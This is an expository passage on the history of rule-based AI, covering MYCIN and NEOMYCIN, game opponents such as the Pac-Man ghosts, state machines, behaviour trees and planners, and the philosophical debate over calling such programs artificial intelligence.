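When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. In ordinary cases they went straight from the evidence to the conclusion, so they had not simply left out steps that someone could put back. Rewriting the rules as chains of causes would not necessarily have made a better program, because doctors cannot directly observe many of the steps in an infection. For example, they often infer how the organism entered the body after they have made the diagnosis.

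### Strategy in the order of conditions

Clancey's other objection concerned the order of the conditions within a rule. MYCIN's rule about alcoholism has five:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence that the infection is due to pneumococcus (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

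The order of the conditions makes no difference logically, because the rule requires all five. But MONITOR started at the top and tried to establish each condition before moving to the next. Because of the first and third conditions, the program had to establish that the infection was meningitis, and then that it was bacterial, before it considered particular bacteria. Moving from the general to the specific is a sensible strategy, but no rule states it. When a doctor asked WHY, MYCIN could list the conditions but could not explain their order.

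The fourth condition, that the patient is over 17, is there to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, not as evidence of pneumococcus. Swapping the last two conditions would not change the rule's conclusions, but MYCIN would then ask doctors about alcoholism even when the patient is a young child.

The guard's ladder had a similar problem. MYCIN's designers had avoided putting their rules in a ladder, but the order of the conditions within a rule still mattered. Moving the flee test changed what the guard did, while rearranging a MYCIN rule's conditions had a milder effect, mainly changing which questions the program asked. Shortliffe advised rule writers to put the most widely used attributes first, so that the program could reject a rule early and skip the remaining questions.

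This was enough for a program that gave advice, but it caused trouble when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes a student who suggested *Neisseria* and gave the patient's age, 34, as evidence. MYCIN had a rule that used an age between 15 and 55 as evidence for this organism, but GUIDON told the student that the age was not evidence because MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions. The rules did not distinguish between age used as evidence, as in this rule, and age used only to avoid silly questions, as in the rule about alcoholism.

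The order of the rules caused a different problem for students. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order their authors had entered them, so its questions jumped between topics. In one consultation it asked about alcoholism, then asked three questions relevant to another organism, and then asked whether the patient's spleen had been removed. Alcoholism and a missing spleen both bear on pneumococcus, and a doctor who suspected pneumococcus would probably have asked about them together. The order did not affect MYCIN's advice, since it tried all the rules anyway, but students could not learn from its questions how to conduct a diagnosis.

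### NEOMYCIN

Around 1980, Clancey went through MYCIN's rules, by then about 400, to see how to reorganize them for teaching. He identified three kinds of knowledge that the rules left out or left implicit. *Strategy* is the plan for deciding what to consider next, *structure* is the way diseases and symptoms fall into categories, and *support* is the reason a rule is true. He and Reed Letsinger then built NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy and the structure separate from the rules.

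They took much of the strategy from Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known as a good teacher. In recordings of his classes, Beckett told students to ask a few general questions before "zeroing in", and to think of serious causes as well as common ones. This advice isn't specific to any disease, so Clancey could write it as rules without medical terms. One of these metarules, or rules about how to use other rules, is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". When the program is considering bacterial meningitis, it looks up the disease's unusual causes in its medical knowledge and investigates them.

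By 1983, NEOMYCIN had 74 metarules, grouped into 30 tasks such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding. The metarules controlled every question and inference, and the program no longer used MYCIN's backward chaining. It could form a hypothesis from the patient's first complaints, then consider the alternatives. MYCIN always worked down from the most general category, which was practical only because it covered few diseases.

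The metarules also let NEOMYCIN give a new kind of explanation when the doctor typed WHY. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) shows a consultation about a woman with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. When the program asked whether she had a fever, it explained that it was trying to decide whether she had an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Later it asked whether she had been in the hospital recently, and explained that it was looking generally into her medical history and still had general questions to ask.

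NEOMYCIN only partly met Clancey's objections. It made the strategy and structure explicit, but he deliberately left out the medical reasons, since one can always ask for the reason behind a reason. In trials, Hasling and colleagues found that explanations of strategy were of limited use to beginners, who needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the explanations. The work was also slow. Clancey spent many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, trying to establish what each condition was for.

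Order still mattered in NEOMYCIN. In some tasks, the program tried metarules in order of preference until it achieved the goal, considering common causes before unusual ones, for example. This was close to running a ladder of if-then rules, but the designers marked the order as part of the strategy so that nobody would have to guess whether it mattered. The program still could not explain why its metarules came in that order, and Hasling and colleagues listed such explanations as a possible addition.

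## Game opponents built from rules, states and behaviour trees

A game opponent never has to ask questions as MYCIN did, because the game already stores every fact about its own world. But it must choose an action many times a second, and the person playing against it should enjoy the contest. Designers have met these demands with methods ranging from a few lines of arithmetic to rule sets much like R1's.

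### Pac-Man's ghosts

In *Pac-Man*, an arcade game that the Japanese company Namco released in 1980, the player steers a round yellow character through a maze, eating dots, while four ghosts try to catch him. Pittman (2015), in *The Pac-Man Dossier*, set out the ghosts' rules from the machine's program code and extensive observation of play. The game divides the screen into a grid of tiles, 28 across and 36 down. Each ghost has a target tile, and all four use the same method to move toward their targets. When they chase Pac-Man, only the choice of target differs:

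| Ghost | Target tile during a chase |
|---|---|
| Blinky (red) | Pac-Man's own tile |
| Pinky (pink) | the tile four ahead of Pac-Man |
| Inky (blue) | the end of a line that starts at Blinky, passes through the tile two ahead of Pac-Man, and continues for the same distance again |
| Clyde (orange) | Pac-Man's tile if it is at least eight tiles away, otherwise a fixed tile near Clyde's own corner |

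The game calculates Inky's target from the positions of Blinky and Pac-Man and the direction Pac-Man is moving. Each tile has a column number, counted from the left, and a row number, counted from the top. If Blinky is at (20,14) and Pac-Man is at (14,20), moving left, the point two tiles ahead of Pac-Man is (12,20). That point is 8 columns to the left of Blinky and 6 rows below him. Inky's target is the same distance again in the same direction, at (12 − 8, 20 + 6), or (4,26). Walls don't affect the calculation.

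If Blinky moves in to (14,18) while Pac-Man stays still, Inky's target moves to (10,22), much nearer Pac-Man. Inky therefore tends to keep away from Pac-Man while Blinky is far off and to approach when Blinky does, which can look like teamwork.

A ghost chooses its direction one tile before it reaches a junction. It cannot choose to turn back, so at a crossroads it usually has three exits to compare. For each exit, the game measures the straight-line distance to the target from the first tile beyond the junction, and the ghost takes the exit with the shortest distance. Suppose Inky is moving left toward a crossroads at (6,23), and his target is still (4,26). The tile above the crossroads is about 4.5 tiles from the target, the one to the left about 3.2, and the one below about 2.8, so he turns down. If exits tie, the game picks the first of them in the order up, left, down, right. Because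 the method ignores walls beyond the junction, a ghost sometimes takes the longer way round.

The ghosts alternate between chasing Pac-Man and "scattering". On the first level they scatter four times, for 7, 7, 5 and 5 seconds, with a 20-second chase after each of the first three and an indefinite chase after the last. During a scatter period, each ghost heads for a fixed target just outside the maze, near its own corner. It can't reach the target, so it circles nearby until the next chase begins. From the second level on, the third chase lasts more than 17 minutes and the last scatter only a sixtieth of a second, so the player effectively gets three breaks instead of four. Pac-Man can also frighten the ghosts by eating one of four large dots. On early levels they then turn blue and wander, and he can eat them for extra points.

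Toru Iwatani, the game's designer, wanted each ghost to have its own character. Short targeting rules are enough to achieve this because players see only the ghosts' movements and tend to read intentions into them. Blinky follows close behind, while Pinky heads for where Pac-Man is going and seems to be setting an ambush. Clyde approaches boldly and then appears to lose his nerve. His rule uses a single threshold of eight tiles for both approach and retreat, with no gap to limit the switching, so he can circle a motionless Pac-Man forever. The same flaw would look like a mistake in the guard who fled at health 20, but in Clyde it looks like part of his character. Pinky's rule contains a real mistake. When Pac-Man moves up, an arithmetic overflow puts the target four tiles left as well as four tiles up. Players could not distinguish this from Pinky's ordinary behavior.

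Players could memorize winning routes, which they called patterns, because the ghosts always respond to the same situation in the same way. Frightened ghosts choose their turns with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces random-looking numbers by fixed arithmetic, but the game restarts it from the same value at each new level and after each lost life. If the player makes exactly the same moves at the same moments, the ghosts therefore repeat theirs too. A slightly late turn can put Pac-Man in a different tile when a ghost is choosing an exit, and the rest of the pattern may then fail. In the sequel, *Ms. Pac-Man*, the red and pink ghosts move randomly at the start of each board, according to Set Side B's *Jamey Pittman's Pac-Man Grouping Tutorial*.

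A player who knows the rules can also play without a pattern. If Pac-Man turns toward Pinky just before the ghost chooses an exit, Pinky's target may land behind the ghost, which then turns off at the junction.

### Finite-state machines

Scatter, chase and frightened are the main states of a finite-state machine, a controller that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state when specified conditions occur. Formally, the machine has a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of possible inputs I, and a transition function δ, where δ(s, i) is the next state when the machine is in state s and receives input i. A game also attaches an action to each state, such as heading for a corner.

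A guard might have four states. He starts in Patrol, and these conditions move him between states:

| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | the player is visible | Attack |
| Attack | health is below 20 | Flee |
| Attack | the player is out of sight | Search |
| Search | the player is visible | Attack |
| Search | ten seconds have passed | Patrol |
| Flee | health is above 40 | Patrol |

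If none of the conditions for the current state is true, the guard stays in that state. Two conditions can be true at once, as when a wounded guard loses sight of the player during an attack. The state machine then needs a rule for choosing between them. The simplest is to use the first matching line, which makes the lines for each state a short if-else chain.

The current state serves as the guard's memory. The ladder at the beginning of this report used only present facts, so its guard went back to patrolling as soon as the player ducked behind a wall. This guard searches for ten seconds before he resumes patrolling. A guard with health 30 who can see the player keeps attacking if he was already attacking and keeps running if he was already running. The table's gap between 20 and 40 health therefore stops him from switching back and forth, with no extra mechanism.

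With n states, each state can lead to n − 1 others, so there can be up to n(n − 1) transitions. The guard's four states allow 12, of which he uses six. Ten states allow 90, and fifty allow 2,450. Most machines use only a fraction of these, but the designer has to consider the rest to rule them out. Adding one state to a machine with n states creates up to 2n new transitions, n into the new state and n out of it.

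One remedy is to put state machines inside other state machines. Twenty states in a single machine allow 380 transitions. If the designer divides them into four groups of five and allows transitions only within a group or from one whole group to another, the maximum falls to 4 × 20 + 12, or 92. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes a nested machine of this kind, which controls the goalkeeper in the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*. The goalkeeper switches between states such as saving and positioning, and the positioning state is itself a machine, with states for situations such as closing down a striker's angle on the goal. Sestini and colleagues, who work for the game's publisher, Electronic Arts, say that the goalkeeper behaves well overall. But players can notice his sudden changes of state, and the positioning machine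 has become hard to extend and maintain.

The spy game *No One Lives Forever 2* (2002) also used small state machines. Its characters had several goals that competed for control, each with its own machine. Grand Text Auto (2008) presents this as a way to avoid a single large machine, where any change might have unexpected results. But the small machines grew too, as Orkin recalls in *Three States and a Plan* (2006). The game had unfit policemen who stopped to catch their breath during a chase, so the chase machine needed a branch for breathlessness even though no other kind of character used it. Late in development, the team decided that characters should turn on the light when they entered a dark room, and someone had to work out where to insert this behavior in every goal's machine.

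### The scripts of *Age of Empires II*

*Age of Empires II* (1999) is a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds a town and raises an army. A computer player has to manage all of this at once, so a single current state such as Attack would not describe it well. The game instead uses a script of condition-action rules. Its documentation calls this system an expert system, according to the summary in ./make all's *Age of Empire II AI Expert System*.

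A rule in such a script lists facts, then an arrow, then actions. *Three ways to get the AI to attack*, a discussion on the game's forum, includes a typical rule. If the computer player can build a house, its existing houses have room for fewer than four more people, and the population limit leaves room for more than three, then it builds one. The notation, with every part in parentheses, resembles Lisp, the programming language that McCarthy designed.

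The scripts resemble R1 in more than notation. The rules are data in a text file, and a separate program in the game reads them and controls when they run. A player can edit the rules in an ordinary text editor and restart the match to see how the computer player behaves. The scripts also have a small working memory. In an example from *Intro To Commands*, a reference guide for script writers, one rule stores the number 2 under a name, and another compares each enemy's castles with that number and warns the computer player's allies if any enemy has more.

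But the program that applies the rules is much simpler than an OPS interpreter. Several times a second it makes a pass through the script and carries out the actions of every rule whose facts are true. It has no conflict resolution, so it can build a house, train a soldier and send a message in the same pass, whereas an if-else ladder would stop after building the house.

Unlike an OPS interpreter, the *Age of Empires II* program also fires a rule repeatedly on the same facts until one of the rule's actions disables it. The castle rule, as the guide gives it, would repeat its warning on every pass for as long as the enemy had enough castles. To control this repetition, a script writer can, for example, have one rule launch the first attack after 1,100 seconds, start a timer and disable itself. A second rule can then launch another attack when the timer has run out and at least 12 soldiers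 are available.

The scripts therefore fall somewhere between an if-else ladder and an expert system. They don't chain backward or explain their conclusions as MYCIN did, but a strategy game has little need of either.

### Behavior trees and *Halo 2*

A behavior tree is a hierarchy of tasks, checked repeatedly from the top, that decides what a game character does. Its lowest branches test a condition or perform an action, and the nodes above them control the order. A *selector* tries its branches in turn until one succeeds, while a *sequence* runs its branches in turn until one fails. Each branch returns success, failure or, if an action such as walking to a door is still under way, "running". *ORDER* (2026) describes this third result for robots that use the same method.

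The guard's rules could form this tree:

- Selector:
  - Sequence: health is below 20, then a selector:
    - Sequence: the exit is open, then run to the exit
    - Surrender
  - Sequence: the player is visible, then a selector:
    - Sequence: the guard has ammunition, then shoot
    - Charge
  - Patrol

The selector at the top is an if-else ladder with three rungs: if health is below 20, run the flee branch; else, if the player is visible, run the second branch; else, patrol. In McCarthy's notation it is (p₁ → T₁, p₂ → T₂, true → T₃), except that each T can now be a whole tree. The flee branch contains its own ladder, so the designer can handle the blocked exit there. In the original ladder, that exception needed a separate rung above the flee rule that repeated the health test.

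This equivalence holds only if a branch always succeeds or keeps running once its condition is true. Suppose the guard has ammunition but his gun jams, and the shooting action reports failure. The inner selector then tries its next branch, and he charges. McCarthy's expression would stay with the first true test, whatever happened afterward. A behavior tree can therefore recover from some failures that nobody wrote a condition for, as long as the action reports them.

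*Halo 2* (2004), a science-fiction shooter, brought the method to wide attention. Isla's *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (2005) describes a structure of about 50 behaviors, including fighting, searching, fleeing and getting into vehicles. The structure was not strictly a tree, because the same behavior could appear in several places. Some parts ran their branches in sequence or chose one at random, but the most common arrangement by far was a prioritized list. The program ran the first behavior on the list that could run, but a higher one could interrupt it at any later check. The program had to check the list at least 30 times a second. Other games check less often, and *The Behavior Tree Starter Kit*, in Game AI Pro, gives every other frame or five times a second as common choices.

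A fixed list of priorities is awkward when the right order depends on the situation. Characters in *Halo 2* normally preferred fighting to getting into a nearby vehicle, but if the player was in the vehicle, they were supposed to join him. Isla solved this with an "impulse", a condition with a pointer to a behavior elsewhere in the structure. The list then began with the exception, as in Rivest's decision lists: if the player is in a vehicle, get in; else fight; else get into a vehicle.

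Position mattered here, as it did in the guard's ladder. Isla observed that a behavior's place in the tree affects the decision as much as its own conditions do. When a leader died, for instance, the game added an impulse to flee at a particular point in the tree for a second or two, and everything above that point took precedence. Had the game made the character run at once, it might have interrupted something more important, such as getting into the player's vehicle.

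The designers also used insertions to give creatures different characters. The cowardly grunts had the same basic structure as other creatures, but with an unusual number of impulses to retreat.

Behavior trees spread from games to robotics, and Sestini and colleagues count them among the most widely used methods in games today. They are easy to read and rearrange, but the designer has to decide every response beforehand. *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025) adds that trees have grown so large that developers find them hard to navigate and debug, especially when a character meets a situation nobody considered.

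### Trees written by language models

Since a behavior tree can be written as a short text, a large language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, can write one. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company Tencent that does this for shooters. The language model receives a description of a strategy and writes a tree from the top down, one level at a time. The tree then controls a character in the game. Afterward, the language model revises the tree using the results, such as numbers of kills and deaths, and another model's analysis of the movements on a map. The system produces several trees in each round and keeps the best.

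The language model builds the behaviour tree before play begins, because it would be too slow to choose each move in a shooter. Small neural networks carry out some of the actions, such as moving around obstacles. The tree is as easy to read as one written by hand. Xu and colleagues' simplest example is an if-else rule with two branches: the character shoots if an enemy is in view and otherwise moves toward an enemy's location.

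Tencent tested the system on shooters that players had made on its *Yuan Meng Star* platform. The published evidence is more limited than the paper's title suggests. It includes two runs in which the trees got better at reducing the time between kills, and pictures of characters playing nine games at once. Xu and colleagues say that copyright kept them from showing more of the games and that broader internal tests gave consistent results.

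Robotics researchers have measured more directly whether language models can write usable behaviour trees. *BTGenBot-2* (2026) trained a small model to write them. With a program to detect and repair errors, the model's trees succeeded on about 90% of tasks when the prompt contained no example and 98% when it contained one. Large commercial models averaged around 80% with one example, but the comparison is already dated because they included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

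Other work in 2026 points to the same weakness in models without such help. *ORDER* reports that small models often produce trees with invalid syntax, which the robot's software cannot run. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) finds that earlier systems needed special training, several examples or elaborate prompts to write trees reliably, and suggests that language models have difficulty with the hierarchy and repeated checking. Syntax errors are easy to detect, but a valid tree with two branches in the wrong order runs without an error message, as in the case of the guard who shoots when he should flee.

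### Scores, plans and search

Utility scoring replaces the fixed order of a ladder with numbers. The program calculates a score for every available action and carries out one of the best. *The Sims* (2000), a game about the daily lives of simulated people, is the usual example. Its characters have needs such as food and sleep, which the objects around them can satisfy. In a simplified version, the score is the strength of a need times the benefit an object provides. For a character with a hunger of 0.8 and a tiredness of 0.3, a meal worth 50 points scores 40 and a bed worth 100 points scores 30, so she eats. If the meal reduces her hunger to 0.2, another would score only 10, so she goes to bed without the program needing a rule about whether eating comes before sleeping.

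The strategy game *Battle for Wesnoth* uses the same principle to command an army. According to the Wesnoth wiki's *Wesnoth AI Framework*, each candidate action has one function that calculates its score and another that carries it out. The program scores all the candidates, carries out the highest-scoring one and repeats both steps until no candidate has a valid score.

Scores handle gradual trade-offs better than a ladder does, since a guard could weigh his wounds against his distance from the exit, but they are worse at strict priorities. Isla considered scoring for *Halo 2* and decided against it for the main decisions. He wrote that designers can adjust the numbers to put two or three behaviors in a particular order, but that doing this for twenty or more is almost impossible. Two nearly equal scores can also make a character dither between behaviors, so many such systems add a bonus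 to whatever the character is already doing.

Planning works out a series of actions that leads to a goal. The shooter *F.E.A.R.* (2005) combined it with a finite-state machine that had only three states: one for going somewhere, one for playing an animation, and a variant of the animation state for using an object. Jeff Orkin, who worked on the game, reasoned that moving and playing animations are all that a game character does. The difficult part is deciding when to do which, and *F.E.A.R.* used a planner for that.

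The planner knows each action's preconditions, which must be true before the action can start, and its effects. Suppose a soldier with an empty gun has the goal of killing the player:

1. Attacking would achieve the goal, but its precondition is a loaded weapon.
2. Reloading has the effect that the weapon is loaded, and the soldier can reload now.
3. The plan is therefore to reload and then attack.

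This resembles backward chaining in MYCIN, except that a planner's chains end in actions that make facts true, while MYCIN's ended in facts that were already true or that the doctor could supply. When several plans would work, *F.E.A.R.* chose the one with the lowest total cost using A\*, a search method that games more often use to find the shortest path across a map.

Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier fired his gun, while the assassin clung to a wall and leapt down to attack with his fists. The rat had no action that could kill anyone, so the planner found no plan for killing the enemy and the rat went on patrolling. The planner worked out the actions, but the goals were still ranked by priority, and the program pursued the highest one it could.

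The soldiers could also recover from setbacks. If the player held a door shut, a soldier would try to open it, fail, and make a new plan to kick it. If that failed too, he would dive through the window. Nobody had scripted this sequence; the game recorded each failure in the soldier's working memory and used it to make the next plan. Having characters turn on the lights, which had required changes throughout *No One Lives Forever 2*, would have needed only a new action and a new precondition for walking. But Sestini and colleagues point out that the search needs a lot of computation as actions and facts multiply, and that people still have to describe every action by hand.

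Chess programs search too, but they have to allow for an opponent's replies. Suppose a program can make move A or move B, and scores positions by how good they are for it. After A, the opponent can choose between replies that lead to scores of 3 and −5. After B, the replies lead to 1 and 0. A good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and the program plays B. Repeating this reasoning for later moves produces a game tree, which soon becomes far too large to search to the end, so the program stops at some depth and estimates the value of each position it reaches.

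In a traditional chess program, people write the rules for those estimates, such as how many points a knight is worth. The program then chooses B by comparing possible futures, without needing a rule for that particular position. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second. Because chess programs search in this way, "just if-else" is a poor description of them. It fits Clyde or the guard much better, since they respond to the present situation without considering what the player might do next. The planner in *F.E.A.R.* also looked ahead, but only along the soldier's own actions, and it made another plan if the player interfered.

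### Beatable opponents and hidden advantages

Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, argues that a game opponent should serve only to give the player a compelling experience. For this reason, designers often hold it back, whereas a chess program normally tries to find the best move. A guard in a shooter who never missed would be easy to program but miserable to play against. The scatter periods in *Pac-Man* exist because Iwatani wanted the attacks to come in waves. Even for opponents that learn, Sestini and colleagues' requirements include a suitable standard of play rather than a superhuman one.

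The player also has to understand what the opponent is doing. Isla wanted players of *Halo 2* to be able to explain a grunt's actions, for example, that it ran from the energy sword because it was scared, then turned to fight because it was cornered. *F.E.A.R.* used dialogue for this. A soldier under fire who failed to move would shout that he had nowhere to go, which made standing still look like a considered choice. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements. The game had no mechanism for sending any, but the player would soon meet more soldiers and assume that they had answered the call. The program chose the lines after it had decided what the soldiers would do, but one player wrote on a forum that the soldiers gave each other orders and then actually obeyed them.

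Orkin's team had written no flanking behavior, though the soldiers sometimes appeared to flank the player. This happened when a soldier moving to the nearest safe cover had to go around a wall and came out beside the player.

Other opponents could not challenge the player on their own, so designers gave them advantages that the player could not see. Adam Isgreen, creative director of the *Age of Empires* series, told PCGamesN that the computer player in the original *Age of Empires II* received free resources. It could also see the whole map, according to Benson's *The AI In 'Age Of Empires 2' Has Been Cheating*.

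The 2019 edition of the game came with a new computer player that did not cheat. Isgreen told Intel that one of the new players could defeat seven of the old ones together, even though the old ones received free resources. If so, much of the original's weakness came from its script, and the extra resources had been making up for poor decisions.

Racing games often use rubber-banding, in which computer-controlled cars slow down when they are ahead of the player and speed up when they are behind. Lecture notes from the University of Michigan warn that players can easily notice this and find it unfair. Players who understand the rule can also exploit it, for instance by driving slowly until the end of the race.

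## Why rule-following programs were called artificial intelligence

People have called both MYCIN and the *Pac-Man* ghosts artificial intelligence, although they have little in common beyond following rules that people wrote. Researchers and game designers had four main reasons for using the name, and these do not apply equally well to both programs.

| Reason for the name | MYCIN | A *Pac-Man* ghost |
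|---|---|---|
| It does something that takes intelligence in people | yes | only slightly |
| It manipulates symbols | yes | in a weak sense |
| It contains expert knowledge | yes | no |
| It seems intelligent to an observer | partly | yes |

### Tasks that take intelligence in people

The name "artificial intelligence" goes back to *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The proposal requested $13,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation for ten researchers to spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer. The researchers would work from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

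A mailing list that McCarthy kept after the meeting describes the aim as making a machine behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Minsky's version, which was to make machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Both definitions concern what a machine does, so a program can meet them whether or not it thinks.

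MYCIN easily meets definitions of artificial intelligence based on whether a task would require intelligence in a person. Doctors train for years to choose antibiotics for meningitis, and outside specialists rated MYCIN's choices at least as highly as those of the Stanford faculty. The ghosts in Pac-Man barely meet these definitions. Chasing someone through a maze takes a little intelligence, and Pinky's method of heading for where the player is going is sensible. But the ghosts choose turns by straight-line distance and ignore the walls, which would not seem very intelligent in a person.

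Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four men who signed the proposal, might have rejected both programs. He wrote that a programmer ordinarily gives a machine rules for every contingency and expects it to follow them "slavishly", with no originality or common sense. He had been trying to get beyond this, on and off, for about five years. He conjectured that originality needs some randomness, guided by foresight. He expected chaos if a program executed a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps. Frightened ghosts choose their turns with random-looking numbers, but this doesn't make their behavior original.

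In 1955, Rochester saw rule-following as what artificial intelligence should improve on. Twenty years later, it was one of the field's main methods, partly because researchers had come to see rules as symbols a program could reason with, as well as instructions for it to carry out.

### Symbols and the Chinese room

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) described what they called a physical symbol system. Its symbols are physical patterns that it can combine into expressions, and it has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out.

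Newell and Simon hypothesized that symbol systems have the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that people could organize any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which helps doctors decide what kind of cause to look for even though some diseases have other causes. They stressed that the hypothesis could be false.

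MYCIN fits the definition well. The statement "The gram stain of organism 1 is negative" designates a fact about a real bacterium, since the program's advice depends on it, and each rule is an expression that the inference engine can interpret. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, defines artificial intelligence in these terms, as the study of "symbolic, nonalgorithmic methods of problem solving". An algorithm, in this sense, is a procedure guaranteed to find the right answer or show that none exists. A safecracker who tries every combination on a safe with three dials is following an algorithm, while one who listens for the tumblers to drop is using a heuristic.

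According to the chapter, computers had mostly done calculations and data processing, whereas most of what a doctor knows is not numerical, and few medical problems have an algorithm that is both practical and valid. The word "nonalgorithmic" is slightly misleading here, because MYCIN's inference engine followed a definite procedure, although its advice was not guaranteed to be correct.

A ghost in Pac-Man fits less well. Pac-Man's coordinates designate him, since the ghost's movements depend on them, but the ghost's program only does arithmetic on the coordinates and has no rules stored as data for another program to interpret.

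The definition of a symbol system is also very broad. Newell and Simon acknowledged that it comes close to describing every general-purpose computer, so a computer running a payroll program is as much a symbol system as one running MYCIN. They claimed only that people could organize such a machine to be intelligent. They measured a system's actual intelligence by how well it achieves its ends in the face of variations and difficulties. Narrow tasks reveal little about this ability because a programmer can foresee all the variations. This counts heavily against a ghost, which never leaves its maze, and somewhat against MYCIN, which could handle only patients whose illnesses fitted its categories.

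In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that manipulating symbols could never be enough for understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader will infer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could answer similar questions.

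Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify the Chinese symbols purely by their shapes and specify which ones he should hand back in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside regard some of the writing as a story and some as questions about it. They regard the symbols he hands back as answers, and these are as good as a native speaker's. His argument then runs:

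1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding, in a computer or in anything else.

According to the "systems reply", which Searle heard from colleagues at Berkeley, the conclusion doesn't follow because the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

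This answer is not decisive, because it assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside him understands, and defenders of the reply can deny that. Searle also anticipated this objection. He argued that the part of him that handles English knows the stories are about hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. But the dispute is over whether following such rules well enough could amount to knowing about hamburgers.

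Whether Searle is right matters little for MYCIN. He attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. MYCIN's builders wanted it to give good advice about antibiotics, and its score in the meningitis study would be the same even if it understood nothing about bacteria. If Searle is right, though, nobody can infer from the score that MYCIN understood anything about them.

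### Expert knowledge

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Edward Feigenbaum (1977) recalled that people in 1967 always said the program DENDRAL sounded like good chemistry, but asked what it had to do with artificial intelligence. Feigenbaum, who had started DENDRAL with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, answered that "in the knowledge is the power", meaning that a program solves hard problems mainly because of the specialist knowledge it contains, and much less because of the generality and power of its inference method.

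Feigenbaum's first argument was that even people, the best general problem solvers known, are weak outside their specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well.

A program called PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, provides better evidence. The Stanford group built it by removing MYCIN's rules about infections and adding 55 rules about lungs. They developed the new rules from 100 cases, in less than 50 hours with the expert and less than ten person-weeks of programming. On 150 other cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. Agreement with an expert doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right, but the same inference engine worked in two fields of medicine when given different knowledge.

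The program for a Pac-Man ghost contains almost no knowledge to change. Its targeting rule is based on Iwatani's idea of an enjoyable chase, not on anyone's expertise in catching people.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, later joined by his brother Stuart, thought that Feigenbaum's approach rested on a mistake about experts. In their view, beginners follow rules, such as an instructor's advice to change gear at a certain speed. With practice, a driver stops using the rule and responds directly to the situation, because it resembles others he has met. An expert who is asked for rules will therefore give the ones that beginners use, since he no longer has any of his own. If they are right, a program made from those rules can be competent at best.

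Feigenbaum accepted much of this. He thought experts know more than they realize, which is why young doctors must serve internships instead of just reading textbooks. But he believed a patient interviewer could uncover this knowledge by working through many specific problems with the expert. McDermott did much the same when he asked Digital's experts what R1 should have done in each case it got wrong.

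Clancey's physicians followed rules they had trouble justifying, which fits Dreyfus's account of how experts think. The meningitis study counts against the conclusion Dreyfus drew from that account, since a program with explicit rules did about as well as the specialists, evidently without needing to think as they did. Dreyfus could still answer that people had already examined the patients and written the summaries, and that much of a doctor's skill is noticing what belongs in a summary.

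The software engineer David Parnas made a more practical complaint in 1985, when the US government was planning a missile defense system that some people hoped artificial intelligence would help run. He claimed that rules obtained by studying people are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers deal with this by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they find a case that the old ones don't cover. Parnas argued that this usually produces a program whose behavior is hard to understand or predict, so nobody knows when it will fail. He trusted such programs even less than badly structured ordinary ones.

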